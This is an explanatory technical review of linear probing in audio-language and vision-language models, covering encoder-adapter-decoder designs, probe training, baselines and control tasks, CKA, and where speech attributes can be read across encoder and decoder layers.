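# Linear probing of audio-language and vision-language models: where sound and image information lies across the layers

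## How sound and images reach a language model, and what a linear probe is

An audio-language model accepts sound along with text and replies in text. A vision-language model does the same with images. Linear probing is a method for studying what happens to the sound or image inside such a model. A researcher records the numbers that one layer computes for many inputs, then trains a simple linear classifier to predict a known attribute of each input from those numbers, such as who is speaking or which animal a photograph shows. If the classifier does well on inputs outside its training set, the attribute is easy to recover from that layer. Repeating the measurement at every layer shows where the attribute becomes easier or harder to recover.

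Researchers use linear probes on these models because the models often fail on things that are plainly audible or visible. For example, when a model misjudges a speaker's tone of voice, the wrong answer alone doesn't show whether information about the tone was lost on the way into the model, or reached the last layer but didn't affect the reply.

### From a recording or a photograph to a row of vectors

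The part that writes the reply is an ordinary language model. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position, using a mechanism called attention to mix in information from earlier positions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then adds one token to the end of the text and repeats the calculation. This process, called next-token prediction, does not require the input vectors to come from words.

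Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) describe the design that most multimodal models follow in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*. An encoder turns the waveform or image into a sequence of vectors, an adapter maps those vectors into the language model's input space, and the language model, or decoder, predicts text from the result. Papers also call the adapter a projector, a connector or an interface.

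Suppose someone says in an irritated voice that the train leaves at nine, and the recording lasts three seconds. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, processes such a recording. The waveform contains 16,000 measurements a second, or 48,000 in total. The system converts them into a mel spectrogram, a table of the energy in 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds, or about 300 columns here. The encoder that processes this table started from the weights of Whisper large-v3, which OpenAI trained to transcribe speech. Whisper's encoder has 32 layers and vectors of 1280 numbers, according to *Whisper-AuT* (2026). Two steps each halve the number of columns, so each output vector covers roughly 40 milliseconds and the whole sentence becomes about 75 vectors.

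*Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists this model's adapter as a single linear map from 1280 numbers to 4096. *Qwen-Audio* (2023), which describes the system's predecessor, specifies 32 layers of that width for the language model, Qwen-7B. The 75 vectors and the tokens of a written question, such as whether the speaker sounds annoyed, form one input sequence. Training raises the probability of the correct next text token, given the audio and the text so far, so irritation in the voice affects training only where it helps to predict text.

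A photograph of a red car takes a similar route through LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied vision-language model. Its encoder comes from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) gives the input size as 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder divides the picture into a 24-by-24 grid of squares, each 14 pixels wide, and returns one vector per square, 576 in all. In the version that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes, each vector has 1024 numbers, and the adapter widens it to 5120. The photograph fills 576 positions in the language model's input, while a short question about it may fill ten. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) reports that the smaller version pairs a 24-layer encoder with Vicuna-7B, a language model of 32 layers.

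The adapter usually learns from captions. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes this method for the LLaVA family. At first, the encoder and the language model stay fixed, and only the adapter changes, until the language model can reproduce an image's caption from the adapted vectors. This stage trains the adapter to pass on the colour of the car to the extent that captions mention it.

### Adapters, and models without an encoder

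*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that the original LLaVA used the simplest adapter, a single matrix that multiplies each encoder vector. LLaVA-1.5 replaced it with a multilayer perceptron made of two such matrices with a nonlinear function between them. A full-rank linear map from 1280 numbers to 4096 keeps different vectors distinct, and any weighted sum of the old numbers is also a weighted sum of the new ones. A linear probe can therefore, in principle, still read any attribute it could read before the map, although the map can change the distances between vectors a great deal and make the right weights harder to learn from limited data. A multilayer perceptron does not guarantee this, and may make an attribute either easier or harder for a linear probe to read.

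Some adapters also shorten the sequence. The one in Voxtral, a speech model that likewise builds on Whisper, reduces the number of audio vectors fourfold (*Voxtral*, 2025). The Q-Former, which Li, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced for images in *BLIP-2*, compresses more. It is a small transformer with 32 learned query vectors, each of which collects information from all the image vectors through attention. It replaces the 257 vectors of 1024 numbers from a typical image encoder with 32 vectors of 768, less than a tenth as many numbers. Li and colleagues describe this as an information bottleneck. They trained it to keep the visual information most relevant to text, and the language model never receives the information the Q-Former leaves out.

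A few recent models have no encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter version that cuts the raw waveform into 40-millisecond pieces of 640 samples each and projects each piece directly into the decoder's input space. It handles image patches of 48 by 48 pixels the same way, using one matrix multiplication in place of a 550-million-parameter vision encoder. Fuyu-8B, EVE and SOLO tried this earlier, for images only. Harwath and colleagues also study Inkling-Small, an encoder-free model from Thinking Machines.

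Encoder-free models help researchers identify what the decoder itself computes. In a conventional model, the decoder receives vectors that the encoder has already processed in context, so a probe on the decoder layers alone cannot show which of the two produced the information. Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* by choosing Gemma 4 12B. Its projection treats each 40-millisecond piece of audio separately, so anything that depends on a longer stretch of speech must form in the decoder layers.

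The table below compares the sizes. The figures for Qwen2.5-Omni come from Koduru and colleagues, and those for Inkling-Small come from Harwath and colleagues.

| Model | Encoder | Adapter | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 32 layers, width 1280 | linear map | 32 layers, width 4096 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (audio) | 32 layers | multilayer perceptron | 28 layers |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B (images) | 24 layers, width 1024 | two-layer perceptron | 32 layers |
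| Gemma 4 12B | none | linear projection | 48 layers, width 3840 |
| Inkling-Small | none | linear for sound, four-layer perceptron for images | 42 layers, width 4096 |

### Hidden states and token positions

A hidden state is the vector that a layer holds at one position. Hidden states form a grid, with layers along one side and positions along the other. In Qwen2-Audio, the three-second sentence produces 75 audio positions times 33 levels in the decoder, or nearly 2,500 vectors of 4096 numbers each. The decoder has 32 layers, and the input to the first layer counts as another level. Papers differ on whether to include that input, so some layer numbers seem to be off by one. Rahul and colleagues include it and obtain 49 sets of states from Gemma's 48 layers.

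In these decoders, each position can generally attend only to itself and earlier positions. If the recording comes before the question, the states at the audio positions therefore don't depend on the question. The final position can attend to the whole input, and the model predicts the next token from that position's state in the last layer.

A researcher therefore has to choose which token positions to probe as well as which layer. Koduru and colleagues average the vectors at the audio positions into one vector per clip, a step called mean pooling, which loses the order of events. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026) averages over the tokens of the written prompt instead. *EgoArgus* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language assistants, uses the final position, on the grounds that it gathers the context for the answer. A probe that fails at one of these positions may succeed at another.

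### The probe itself

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on hidden states from one layer while the model itself stays frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, write it as

$$\hat{p} = \operatorname{softmax}(W h + b)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $W$ a matrix of weights with one row for each possible label, and $b$ a list of offsets. Each row of $W$ produces a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, which serves as the score for one label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With seven speaking styles and hidden states of 4096 numbers, the probe has 28,679 adjustable numbers, against several billion in the model. For a quantity such as pitch, a single weighted sum predicts the value directly and the probe becomes a linear regression.

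Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because probes take readings without changing the model. Probes are deliberately simple. A powerful classifier could work out the speaker's identity itself from other information in the hidden state, and its success would then reflect the classifier more than the layer. A probe's accuracy also has to be compared with chance. An accuracy of 60 per cent is strong for seven equally common styles, where guessing gives 14 per cent, but weak for two, where guessing gives 50 per cent. The conclusions a score can support depend on the choice of data, baselines and controls.

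### Present, readable and used

A year of a shop's till receipts contains the number of umbrellas it sold. That number is present even if the receipts lie unsorted in boxes, because someone could go through them and count. It becomes readable once a clerk has entered the receipts in a spreadsheet with a column for umbrellas, since adding up the column gives the total. The manager may still not use the number, and may order next year's umbrellas out of habit.

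A linear probe measures how readable information is in a layer, and readability can increase with depth even when the amount of information does not. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a raw listing of the file's bytes. The listing contains at least as much information as the photograph, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph. By the data processing inequality, a layer computed from the previous layer alone cannot hold more information about the input than the previous layer did. In a language model, this limit applies to a whole layer, with all its positions. A single position can gain information in later layers because attention brings it from other positions.

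Low probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an attribute is absent, because the layer may hold it in a form a linear probe cannot read or at positions the probe does not cover. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (Billa, 2026) calls information "present" when a probe can recover it and "accessible" when the language model itself can extract it, so its "present" is closer to "readable" as used above.

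High probe accuracy does not show that the model uses the information, either. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that the probe and the model are trained separately, so a good score shows a correlation between hidden states and a label but leaves open whether the model's own predictions depend on the attribute. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the same caution about their own probes in *Where Does the Sound Go?*. A probe can be far more accurate than the model's own answers. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026) tested both on which of two stretches of speech was higher in pitch. A probe on an early layer of Gemma 4 12B was right 97.9 per cent of the time, while the model's answers were right 49.4 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

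To show that a model uses the information a probe finds, a researcher has to alter the model's hidden states and check whether the output changes. The usual technique is activation patching, which replaces some hidden states with states from another run. Probing studies often skip this step, in which case they show only that the information can be read from the hidden states.

### Where the method came from, and which models it can reach

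Belinkov dates the first work of this kind to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical properties. A year later, Alain and Bengio applied the idea to each layer of image classifiers. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, the error of their probes fell almost without interruption, from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last block. This steady fall is partly due to the set-up, because the probes predicted the same categories that the network had learned to output. There is no reason to expect accuracy to keep rising through to the last layer when probes predict tone of voice in a model trained to produce text.

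Speech researchers then applied layer-wise probes to encoders such as wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, and others applied them to vision models. Most of these studies examined one network by itself and stopped at the encoder's output. Researchers have only recently traced information through whole multimodal models. Koduru and colleagues followed speaking style through every stage of three audio-language models, with Whisper's encoder for comparison. Jo and colleagues fitted identical probes at points along the encoder, adapter and decoder of a system they had assembled themselves. Billa probed two speech models and three vision models at four matching points.

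Linear probing requires access to a model's hidden states. Open-weight models provide it because anyone can download their parameters. According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), no closed model is known to do so, and the published layer studies therefore use open-weight models. Peng and colleagues compared the answers of 19 open models with those of Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did far better on questions about voice and intonation. They could train probes only on open models, and did so on two, because outsiders cannot probe Gemini's layers to find where the sound information lies.

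## Building a probe and reading its accuracy curve

Most of the decisions that can spoil a probing study concern the data, not the classifier, which takes only a few lines of code. They include which speakers to put in the test set and how to estimate the accuracy a probe could reach without the attribute. Rahul and colleagues, Koduru and colleagues, and Billa all trained linear probes on speech, but they made several of these decisions differently, so equal accuracies in their papers do not mean the same thing.

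### From recordings to a table of numbers

A researcher first runs every clip through the frozen model once and saves the hidden states at each layer. Rahul and colleagues did this with the 4,620 training utterances of TIMIT, a corpus of read English sentences with time marks for every speech sound. The utterances produced 357,008 audio positions, each with 49 vectors. Before the full run, the researchers checked that the first utterance produced as many positions as its length implied, because a missing position would attach later labels to the wrong vectors. Even correctly aligned labels are noisy, because each position covers 40 milliseconds and in almost a third of the non-silent positions no single speech sound fills 80 per cent of that time.

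For an attribute of the whole clip, such as the speaker's identity, the next step is mean pooling:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state at position $t$ and $T$ is the number of positions. Each clip becomes one row of a table, with a label and as many columns as the hidden state has numbers. For an attribute that changes from moment to moment, such as pitch, each position gets its own row.

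The researcher then standardises each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, a column of small numbers would need a large weight to affect the prediction, and the usual fitting method penalises large weights. The means and standard deviations have to come from the training rows alone, because otherwise the test rows would influence the probe and the test would no longer measure how well the probe does on new data.

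### Fitting the weights

The usual probe is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Training looks for the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(W,b) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \hat p_i(y_i) + \frac{1}{2CN}\lVert W\rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the number of training rows, $\hat p_i(y_i)$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of row $i$, and $\lVert W\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. The first term, the cross-entropy, is zero when the probe gives every correct label a probability of one, and it grows as those probabilities shrink. A smaller $C$ means a stronger penalty. Koduru and colleagues set it to 0.1 and Billa to 1.0. When the target is a quantity such as pitch, squared error replaces the cross-entropy.

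Alain and Bengio point out that training a linear probe is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. A difference in accuracy between two layers therefore doesn't depend on the probes' starting weights, if training runs long enough. Rahul and colleagues gave every probe the same starting weights and 1,000 updates, and they attribute some erratic results in the deepest layers to the optimiser.

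Hidden states often have more dimensions than the study has clips. Billa trained speaker probes on 2,096 clips (80 per cent of 2,620), while a state in Qwen2-Audio's last layer has 4,096 dimensions. With fewer training clips than dimensions, a linear classifier can generally fit any labelling of those clips perfectly, even a random one, so the probe must be tested on held-out clips. The held-out score still depends on the regularization penalty, because many sets of weights fit the training data equally well and the penalty determines which set is chosen. Alain and Bengio suggest reducing the number of dimensions, for example by keeping a fixed random subset.

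### Choosing the test clips

Suppose a probe predicts whether a speaker is a man or a woman, and each speaker contributes several clips. If the researcher splits the clips at random, nearly every voice in the test set is also in the training set. The probe could learn to recognise individual voices and attach a gender to each, without finding anything that women's voices have in common. Speaker-disjoint folds prevent this by keeping all of a speaker's clips on the same side of the split.

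Koduru and colleagues trained on three of their four speakers and tested on the fourth, repeating this for each speaker in turn. This is a strict test for speaking style, although four voices are a small sample. Rahul and colleagues used five speaker-disjoint folds with similar label proportions in each. Billa used random 80/20 splits that preserve the label proportions, and does not mention grouping by speaker. Billa's emotion recordings come from 91 actors, so the same actor can appear in both the training and test sets. The emotion scores may therefore be partly due to familiar voices.

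Speaker identification cannot use speaker-disjoint folds, because a probe cannot identify a speaker who was absent from training. Rahul and colleagues split each speaker's clips between training and test for this task alone. The resulting closed-set score measures how well a layer separates the voices of speakers in the training set, but not whether it could separate two new voices. If each speaker recorded in a single room, the probe could also be using the room's echo.

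The folds should stay the same at every layer. If the probes at layers 10 and 11 used different test clips, one might do better only because its clips were easier. Rahul and colleagues drew their sample and folds once per task and reused them for all 49 levels and for the controls.

### Baselines and controls

The simplest baseline always predicts the most common label. It matters most when the labels are uneven, as in the task of detecting whether a new word starts within a given 40-millisecond position. Rahul and colleagues report that a predictor that never detects a word start scores 0.47 on this task in macro-F1, which scores each class separately and averages the results, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. That score implies that about 89 per cent of the positions contain no word start, so the same predictor would have a plain accuracy of about 89 per cent.

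When a probe predicts a quantity, the baseline always predicts the training mean. The usual measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation that the probe explains. It is about zero for this baseline and negative for a probe that does worse.

Rahul and colleagues also trained a control probe at each layer on randomly shuffled labels. Its accuracy on held-out data should be close to chance. If it does better, information is leaking from the training set into the test set. This control is a weak test of the probe's capacity to memorise, because each row has its own random label and nothing the probe memorises in training can help it on new rows, however powerful it is.

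*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compares probes that predict parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, with probes trained on a control task. In the control task, every distinct word receives one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "dog" might be labelled a preposition in every sentence. A probe can do well on the control test set only by recognising individual words and remembering their labels. Selectivity is the part-of-speech accuracy minus the control accuracy.

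A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real grammar task and 71.2 per cent on the control, which measures memorising, for a selectivity of 26.0. Adding one hidden layer barely changed accuracy on the real task, at 97.3 per cent, but raised it to 92.8 per cent on the control, so selectivity fell to 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6, while dropout, the most popular way of limiting such probes, did not reliably raise it.

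Control tasks can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer exposes word identity more clearly, so a probe can map each word to its usual part of speech.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind selectivity, that control-task accuracy depends on the probe alone. If it did, a probe would learn the control task equally well on any representation. But a layer from which word identity is easy to extract makes the task easier for every probe, so low selectivity may be due to either the layer or the probe. The paper's own method, which uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, reached 74.48 per cent on the control task. Its selectivity of 19.80 made it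 look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

A good control tests for the shortcut that a particular dataset allows. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning would recover a correct answer when patched in. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting how early a state was. One of the paper's controls shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it. A speech study could similarly shuffle emotion labels within each speaker's clips to check whether the probe detects more than who is talking.

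An untrained network is another useful comparison. Alain and Bengio probed a small network for handwritten digits before any training, and the probes' error fell from 8 to 2 per cent across its randomly initialized layers. Some rise in accuracy can therefore come from the architecture alone.

### Why accuracy can rise when information cannot

In symbols, the limit that the data processing inequality sets on a whole layer is

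$$I(S; H_{k+1}) \le I(S; H_k)$$

where $S$ is the attribute, $H_k$ is the complete set of states at layer $k$, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Yet when Rahul and colleagues probed Gemma 4 12B for pitch, $R^2$ rose from −0.02 at the decoder's input to 0.93 four layers later.

The sound samples contain the pitch, but a linear probe can't read it from Gemma's input vectors, mainly because the probe's output depends on the sign of the waveform and pitch doesn't. Each input vector is a linear projection of 640 samples, so the probe computes a weighted sum of the samples plus a constant. Multiplying every sample by −1 leaves the pitch the same but changes the sign of the weighted sum. Recorded speech contains pieces that start at every point of the wave's cycle, including many that are nearly inverted copies of one another.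 No fixed set of weights can give the same pitch for both members of such a pair, so the probe does best by always predicting the mean. The decoder's nonlinear steps can remove the dependence on sign, and attention can add evidence from earlier pieces.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes this distinction precise. It limits the observer to a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors and defines usable information as

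$$I_{\mathcal V}(h \to s) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log f_{\varnothing}(s)\right] - \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log f_h(s)\right]$$

The first term is the lowest average loss that a predictor in the family can reach without seeing the hidden state $h$, and the second is the lowest it can reach after seeing $h$. If $\mathcal V$ contains only linear classifiers, the held-out loss of a probe estimates the second term. Processing can increase usable information, as in the paper's example of deciphering an intercepted message, so the data processing inequality does not apply to this quantity. The original inequality still holds, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, because deciphering creates no new information.

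The inequality also doesn't apply to mean-pooled vectors, because the pooled vector at one layer is not computed from the pooled vector at the layer before. For example, two clips might contain the same pitches, rising in one and falling in the other. If each state holds only the pitch at its own position, the two averages are identical and no probe trained on them can tell the clips apart. In the next layer, attention can compare each position with earlier ones and store whether the pitch has risen, which makes the averages differ. The pooled vector has then gained information, even though the layer as a whole has not. Pooled accuracy can also fall because information has moved to positions outside the average, or because signals at different positions cancel out.

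A text prompt that is the same for every clip adds no information about the attribute. If it comes before the audio, though, it can still change what the decoder computes from the sound, which is why Rahul and colleagues used no prompt. A prompt that varies from clip to clip, for example because it includes a transcript, adds information of its own, which may raise the probe's accuracy.

Billa gave Qwen2-Audio the same text prompt each time, a request to describe the audio, and averaged the decoder states over all positions, including the text. The average at the adapter's output covers only the audio, so the two averages are not quite comparable. When Billa repeated the decoder probes on only the audio positions in a second speech model, Ultravox, accuracy changed by at most 2.1 percentage points.

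### Checking with nonlinear probes

When linear accuracy falls, the attribute may still be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Koduru and colleagues tested this for speaking style by training a multilayer perceptron with 256 hidden units at 19 layers of four models, mainly at the boundaries between components. Its accuracy was on average 1.0 percentage point lower than the linear probe's, with differences ranging from −4.1 to +0.4 points.

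Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?*, compared probes with one, three and five layers. Their clips come from VoxParadox, a benchmark they built in which the words contradict the voice. For example, an elderly speaker claims to be a child. They probed two audio-language models, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2-Audio, and two separate encoders, HuBERT and CLAP. The accuracy curves for the three probe depths were nearly identical on all ten tasks.

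These results make it unlikely that a small nonlinear probe could recover much more from the same pooled states and the same number of clips. Koduru and colleagues go further and conclude that their linear scores are close to the most anyone could decode at those layers, but the negative differences suggest otherwise. A multilayer perceptron can represent almost anything a linear classifier can, so when it does worse on new speakers, training has missed a better solution that was available. It may have missed better nonlinear solutions too. VoxParadox has even less data, with 200 clips per task. Ten-fold cross-validation leaves about 180 of them to train each probe, so a five-layer network has little chance of learning a complicated pattern.

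The checks also don't test for information that pooling removed before it reached the probes, such as the order of events, and they cover only particular attributes. Billa, for instance, trained only linear probes on speaker identity, so a larger probe might recover some of the loss in the following example.

### One drop in accuracy, several numbers

Billa probed Qwen2-Audio for speaker identity, using 40 speakers from LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook readings. On 524 test clips, accuracy fell from .961 (about 504 correct) at the adapter's output to .589 (about 309 correct) at the last decoder layer. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 1/40, or .025.

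| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | .589 / .961 | 61% |
| Chance-corrected retention | (.589 − .025) / (.961 − .025) | 60% |
| Multiple of chance at the last layer | .589 / .025 | about 24 |
| Growth of the error rate | .411 / .039 | about 10.5 times |

Retention suggests that the decoder loses about two-fifths of the speaker information. The multiple of chance suggests that the information survives well, since the probe is still 24 times better than guessing. The error rate makes the loss look worst, because a nearly perfect probe is now wrong on two clips in five. All four figures are correct, so reporting only one of them emphasizes one view of the result. Reporting both accuracies with the chance level is safest.

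Correcting retention for chance makes a large difference with two classes but very little with 40 speakers. If accuracy on a yes-or-no attribute falls from .70 to .60, plain retention is 86 per cent, but corrected retention is 50 per cent because the margin over guessing has halved from .20 to .10. Billa describes retention as normalised by chance, but the published percentages are plain ratios. Dividing both accuracies by the chance level would leave these ratios unchanged, because the chance level cancels out.

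Retention also depends on the starting accuracy, so comparing it across attributes is risky. An attribute that starts at .961 can reach at most 104 per cent, while one that starts at .242, as word identity does in the same model, could in principle reach 413 per cent. These retention figures show a change in how easily a linear probe can identify 40 familiar voices from an average over positions, and do not measure information in the strict sense.

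The drop is too large to be due to chance. Across Billa's five random splits, accuracy at the last layer had a standard deviation of .022, far less than the fall of .372. But all five splits draw on the same 40 people, so the standard deviation does not measure how much the result would vary with other speakers.

### Peaks and plateaus

Papers often name the layer where a probe does best, but which of 49 noisy scores is highest depends partly on luck, and neighbouring layers may be just as good. Rahul and colleagues therefore also report the earliest layer within one standard error of the peak and the range of layers that reach at least 95 per cent of it. Their probe for gender peaks at layer 8, but every layer from 1 to 33 reaches 95 per cent of that peak, so the exact peak layer is not very informative. Their probe for phone identity (which speech sound is present) peaks at layer 11, with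 a narrower range of 8 to 11.

The heights of two curves can be compared directly only if their baselines are similar. The phone probe reaches a macro-F1 of 0.65 on 57 classes, where always predicting the most common class scores about 0.003. The probe for word starts reaches 0.76, but its baseline is 0.47, so it improves on its baseline by 0.29, compared with about 0.65 for the phone probe.

### What CKA adds, and why it can disagree with a probe

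Some studies plot centered kernel alignment (CKA) next to probe accuracy. CKA needs no labels for training and compares the geometry of two sets of vectors. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced it for comparing layers and networks. Koduru and colleagues use it to compare speaking styles within one layer. Let each row of a matrix $X$ be the pooled state for one sentence in a happy voice, and let the same row of $Y$ be the state for the same sentence and speaker in a whisper. After subtracting the mean of every column, linear CKA is

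$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if the happy clips have the same arrangement relative to one another as the whispered clips, up to rotation and uniform scaling.

In Whisper, CKA between styles stayed between 0.92 and 1.00 at every encoder layer, while the accuracy of a linear probe for style rose from about 50 per cent to over 80. CKA subtracts the column means, which can explain this result. Suppose that whispering adds the same vector $v$ to the state of every sentence. The subtraction removes $v$, so $X$ and $Y$ become identical and CKA is exactly 1, however long $v$ is. A probe can still separate the two styles by measuring how far each state lies along $v$, as long as $v$ is large compared with the spread of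 the sentences in that direction. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) lists this insensitivity to shifts among the properties of linear CKA. Koduru and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that the model represents the two styles similarly, but the score can also be high when there is a large and consistent distance between them.

CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which the states vary most. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ agree perfectly along one direction with a variance of 100 and are unrelated along another with a variance of 1. CKA is then 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999. The second direction has almost no effect on the score, but if it carries the style, a probe can still use it.

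*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the standard formula also inflates similarity when the vectors have many more dimensions than there are examples. For two unrelated sets of $n$ random vectors that spread equally in all $d$ directions, the expected score is roughly $d/(d+n)$ instead of zero. Koduru and colleagues had about 1,500 pairs of clips for each pair of styles, so the expected score would be about 0.46 for an encoder with 1280 dimensions and 0.73 for a decoder with 4096. Real hidden states vary mostly in a few directions, so the actual bias is probably smaller. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), the standard score rose when the researchers added noise or mismatched the pairs, but a debiased version did not.

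A low CKA does not show that information has been lost, either. An invertible linear map that stretches some directions more than others can lower the score sharply, but a linear probe can still recover every attribute it could before. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) therefore warns against using linear CKA as a direct proxy for linear separability, and uses it only to describe the overall geometry.

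## What audio encoders hold at each depth

An attribute that a linear probe can easily recover from the middle of an audio encoder may be hard to recover at its end. Most audio-language models pass only the encoder's final layer to the adapter, so the information remaining in that layer matters most. That information depends largely on how the encoder was trained, because the last layers have to supply what the training task requires.

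### Three ways to train an encoder

Whisper learned from recordings paired with transcripts, so a speaker's age or exact pitch affects its training only where it helps to recognise words.

HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM are self-supervised, meaning they learned from recordings without text. Training hides stretches of the audio, and the model fills them in from the surrounding sound. wav2vec 2.0 picks the right content for each hidden position from a set that includes decoys. HuBERT predicts which cluster the hidden audio belongs to. The clusters come from simple acoustic features in the first round of training and from a middle layer of the first-round model in the second. WavLM follows HuBERT but adds noisy and overlapping speech to the training audio.

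CLAP was trained to match whole recordings with written descriptions, so its training favours information that descriptions mention, including the kind of sound and sometimes the room.

As Harwath and colleagues summarise it, self-supervised encoders usually hold acoustic detail in the lower layers and speech sounds in the middle to later ones, followed by word identity and meaning. Whisper differs in its top layers. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) reports that Whisper's word content rises steadily from the first layer to the last, while information about speech sounds peaks at an intermediate layer and then falls slightly.

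Information about phonemes (the speech sounds that distinguish words) and about whole words falls markedly in the last layers of wav2vec 2.0, but not in HuBERT. *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (2025) traced this difference to HuBERT's second round of training targets. It gave HuBERT wav2vec 2.0's task of choosing among decoys, instead of predicting clusters, and trained it for two rounds, as in the standard version. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) supports this finding with probes taken throughout training. Phoneme identity moved to HuBERT's upper-middle layers under the second-round targets, even when both rounds had run for the same number of updates.

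This is probably because clusters from a middle layer resemble speech sounds, so the last layers need to keep speech sounds readable to predict them. When the model predicts clusters of raw acoustic features instead, the last layers go back to encoding acoustics. The prediction target therefore seems to matter more here than the loss function.

### Grammar in sixteen encoders

*Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the training methods using 116,300 pairs of sentences spoken in one synthetic voice. The sentences in each pair differ by one word or word ending, and only one is acceptable. Of the 71 tasks, 67 concern grammar and four concern concepts, such as whether a kettle or a hammer is used for boiling. The paper uses logistic regression on mean-pooled states from every layer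 of 16 encoders to identify the acceptable sentences, with chance at 50 per cent.

Linear probes on the best layers of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM were over 90 per cent accurate on syntax, 80 to 90 per cent on word endings and about 60 per cent on concepts. These encoders were trained without text, yet they did better than encoders trained for transcription. Their accuracy peaked in the middle to upper layers and fell sharply in the last few. For encoders trained for transcription and those from audio-language models, accuracy held steady or kept rising through the final layer.

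HuBERT is among the models whose scores fell, even though phonemes and words can still be read from its layers near the top. These results are compatible because HuBERT predicts a cluster for each short moment of sound, which requires information about speech sounds but not about whether a whole sentence is grammatical.

Probes may reach some of the high scores without relying on grammar. In the paper's example of a syntax pair, the acceptable sentence contains "that" where the other has "who". If every pair in a task follows this pattern, a probe trained on that task can succeed by detecting "who". He and colleagues argue that minimal pairs force the probe to rely on the grammatical rule, but this holds only if the same word is right in some sentences and wrong in others. When the pattern is fixed, the layer curves may partly show where individual words are easiest to detect. The curves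 also don't show where the encoders hold information about voices, since every sentence has the same voice.

### Voice attributes in self-supervised encoders

In *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) probed 11 versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and a related model for voice attributes. They used data from 1,327 speakers and a perceptron probe with one hidden layer of 500 units. They divided pitch, tempo and energy into high, normal and low.

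Probes predicted pitch most accurately from layer 0 or 1 in all 11 models, with 92 to 93 per cent accuracy on validation clips. Layer 0 here is the output of the convolutional layers that process the waveform before the transformer. Accuracy for tempo peaked much later, at layers 9 to 11 in the 12-layer models, at layer 15 or 24 in the 24-layer models and at the last layer of the 48-layer model. This makes sense because tempo depends on how quickly speech sounds follow one another, and those sounds are easier to identify from the later layers.

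Speaker identity was easiest to read between layers 0 and 7 in ten of the models and at layer 9 in the other. It then generally became harder to read, but in some of the larger models it became easier again in the last layers. Chiu and colleagues do not establish why. Their result is a good reason to doubt the common claim that the final layers retain the words but lose information about the speaker.

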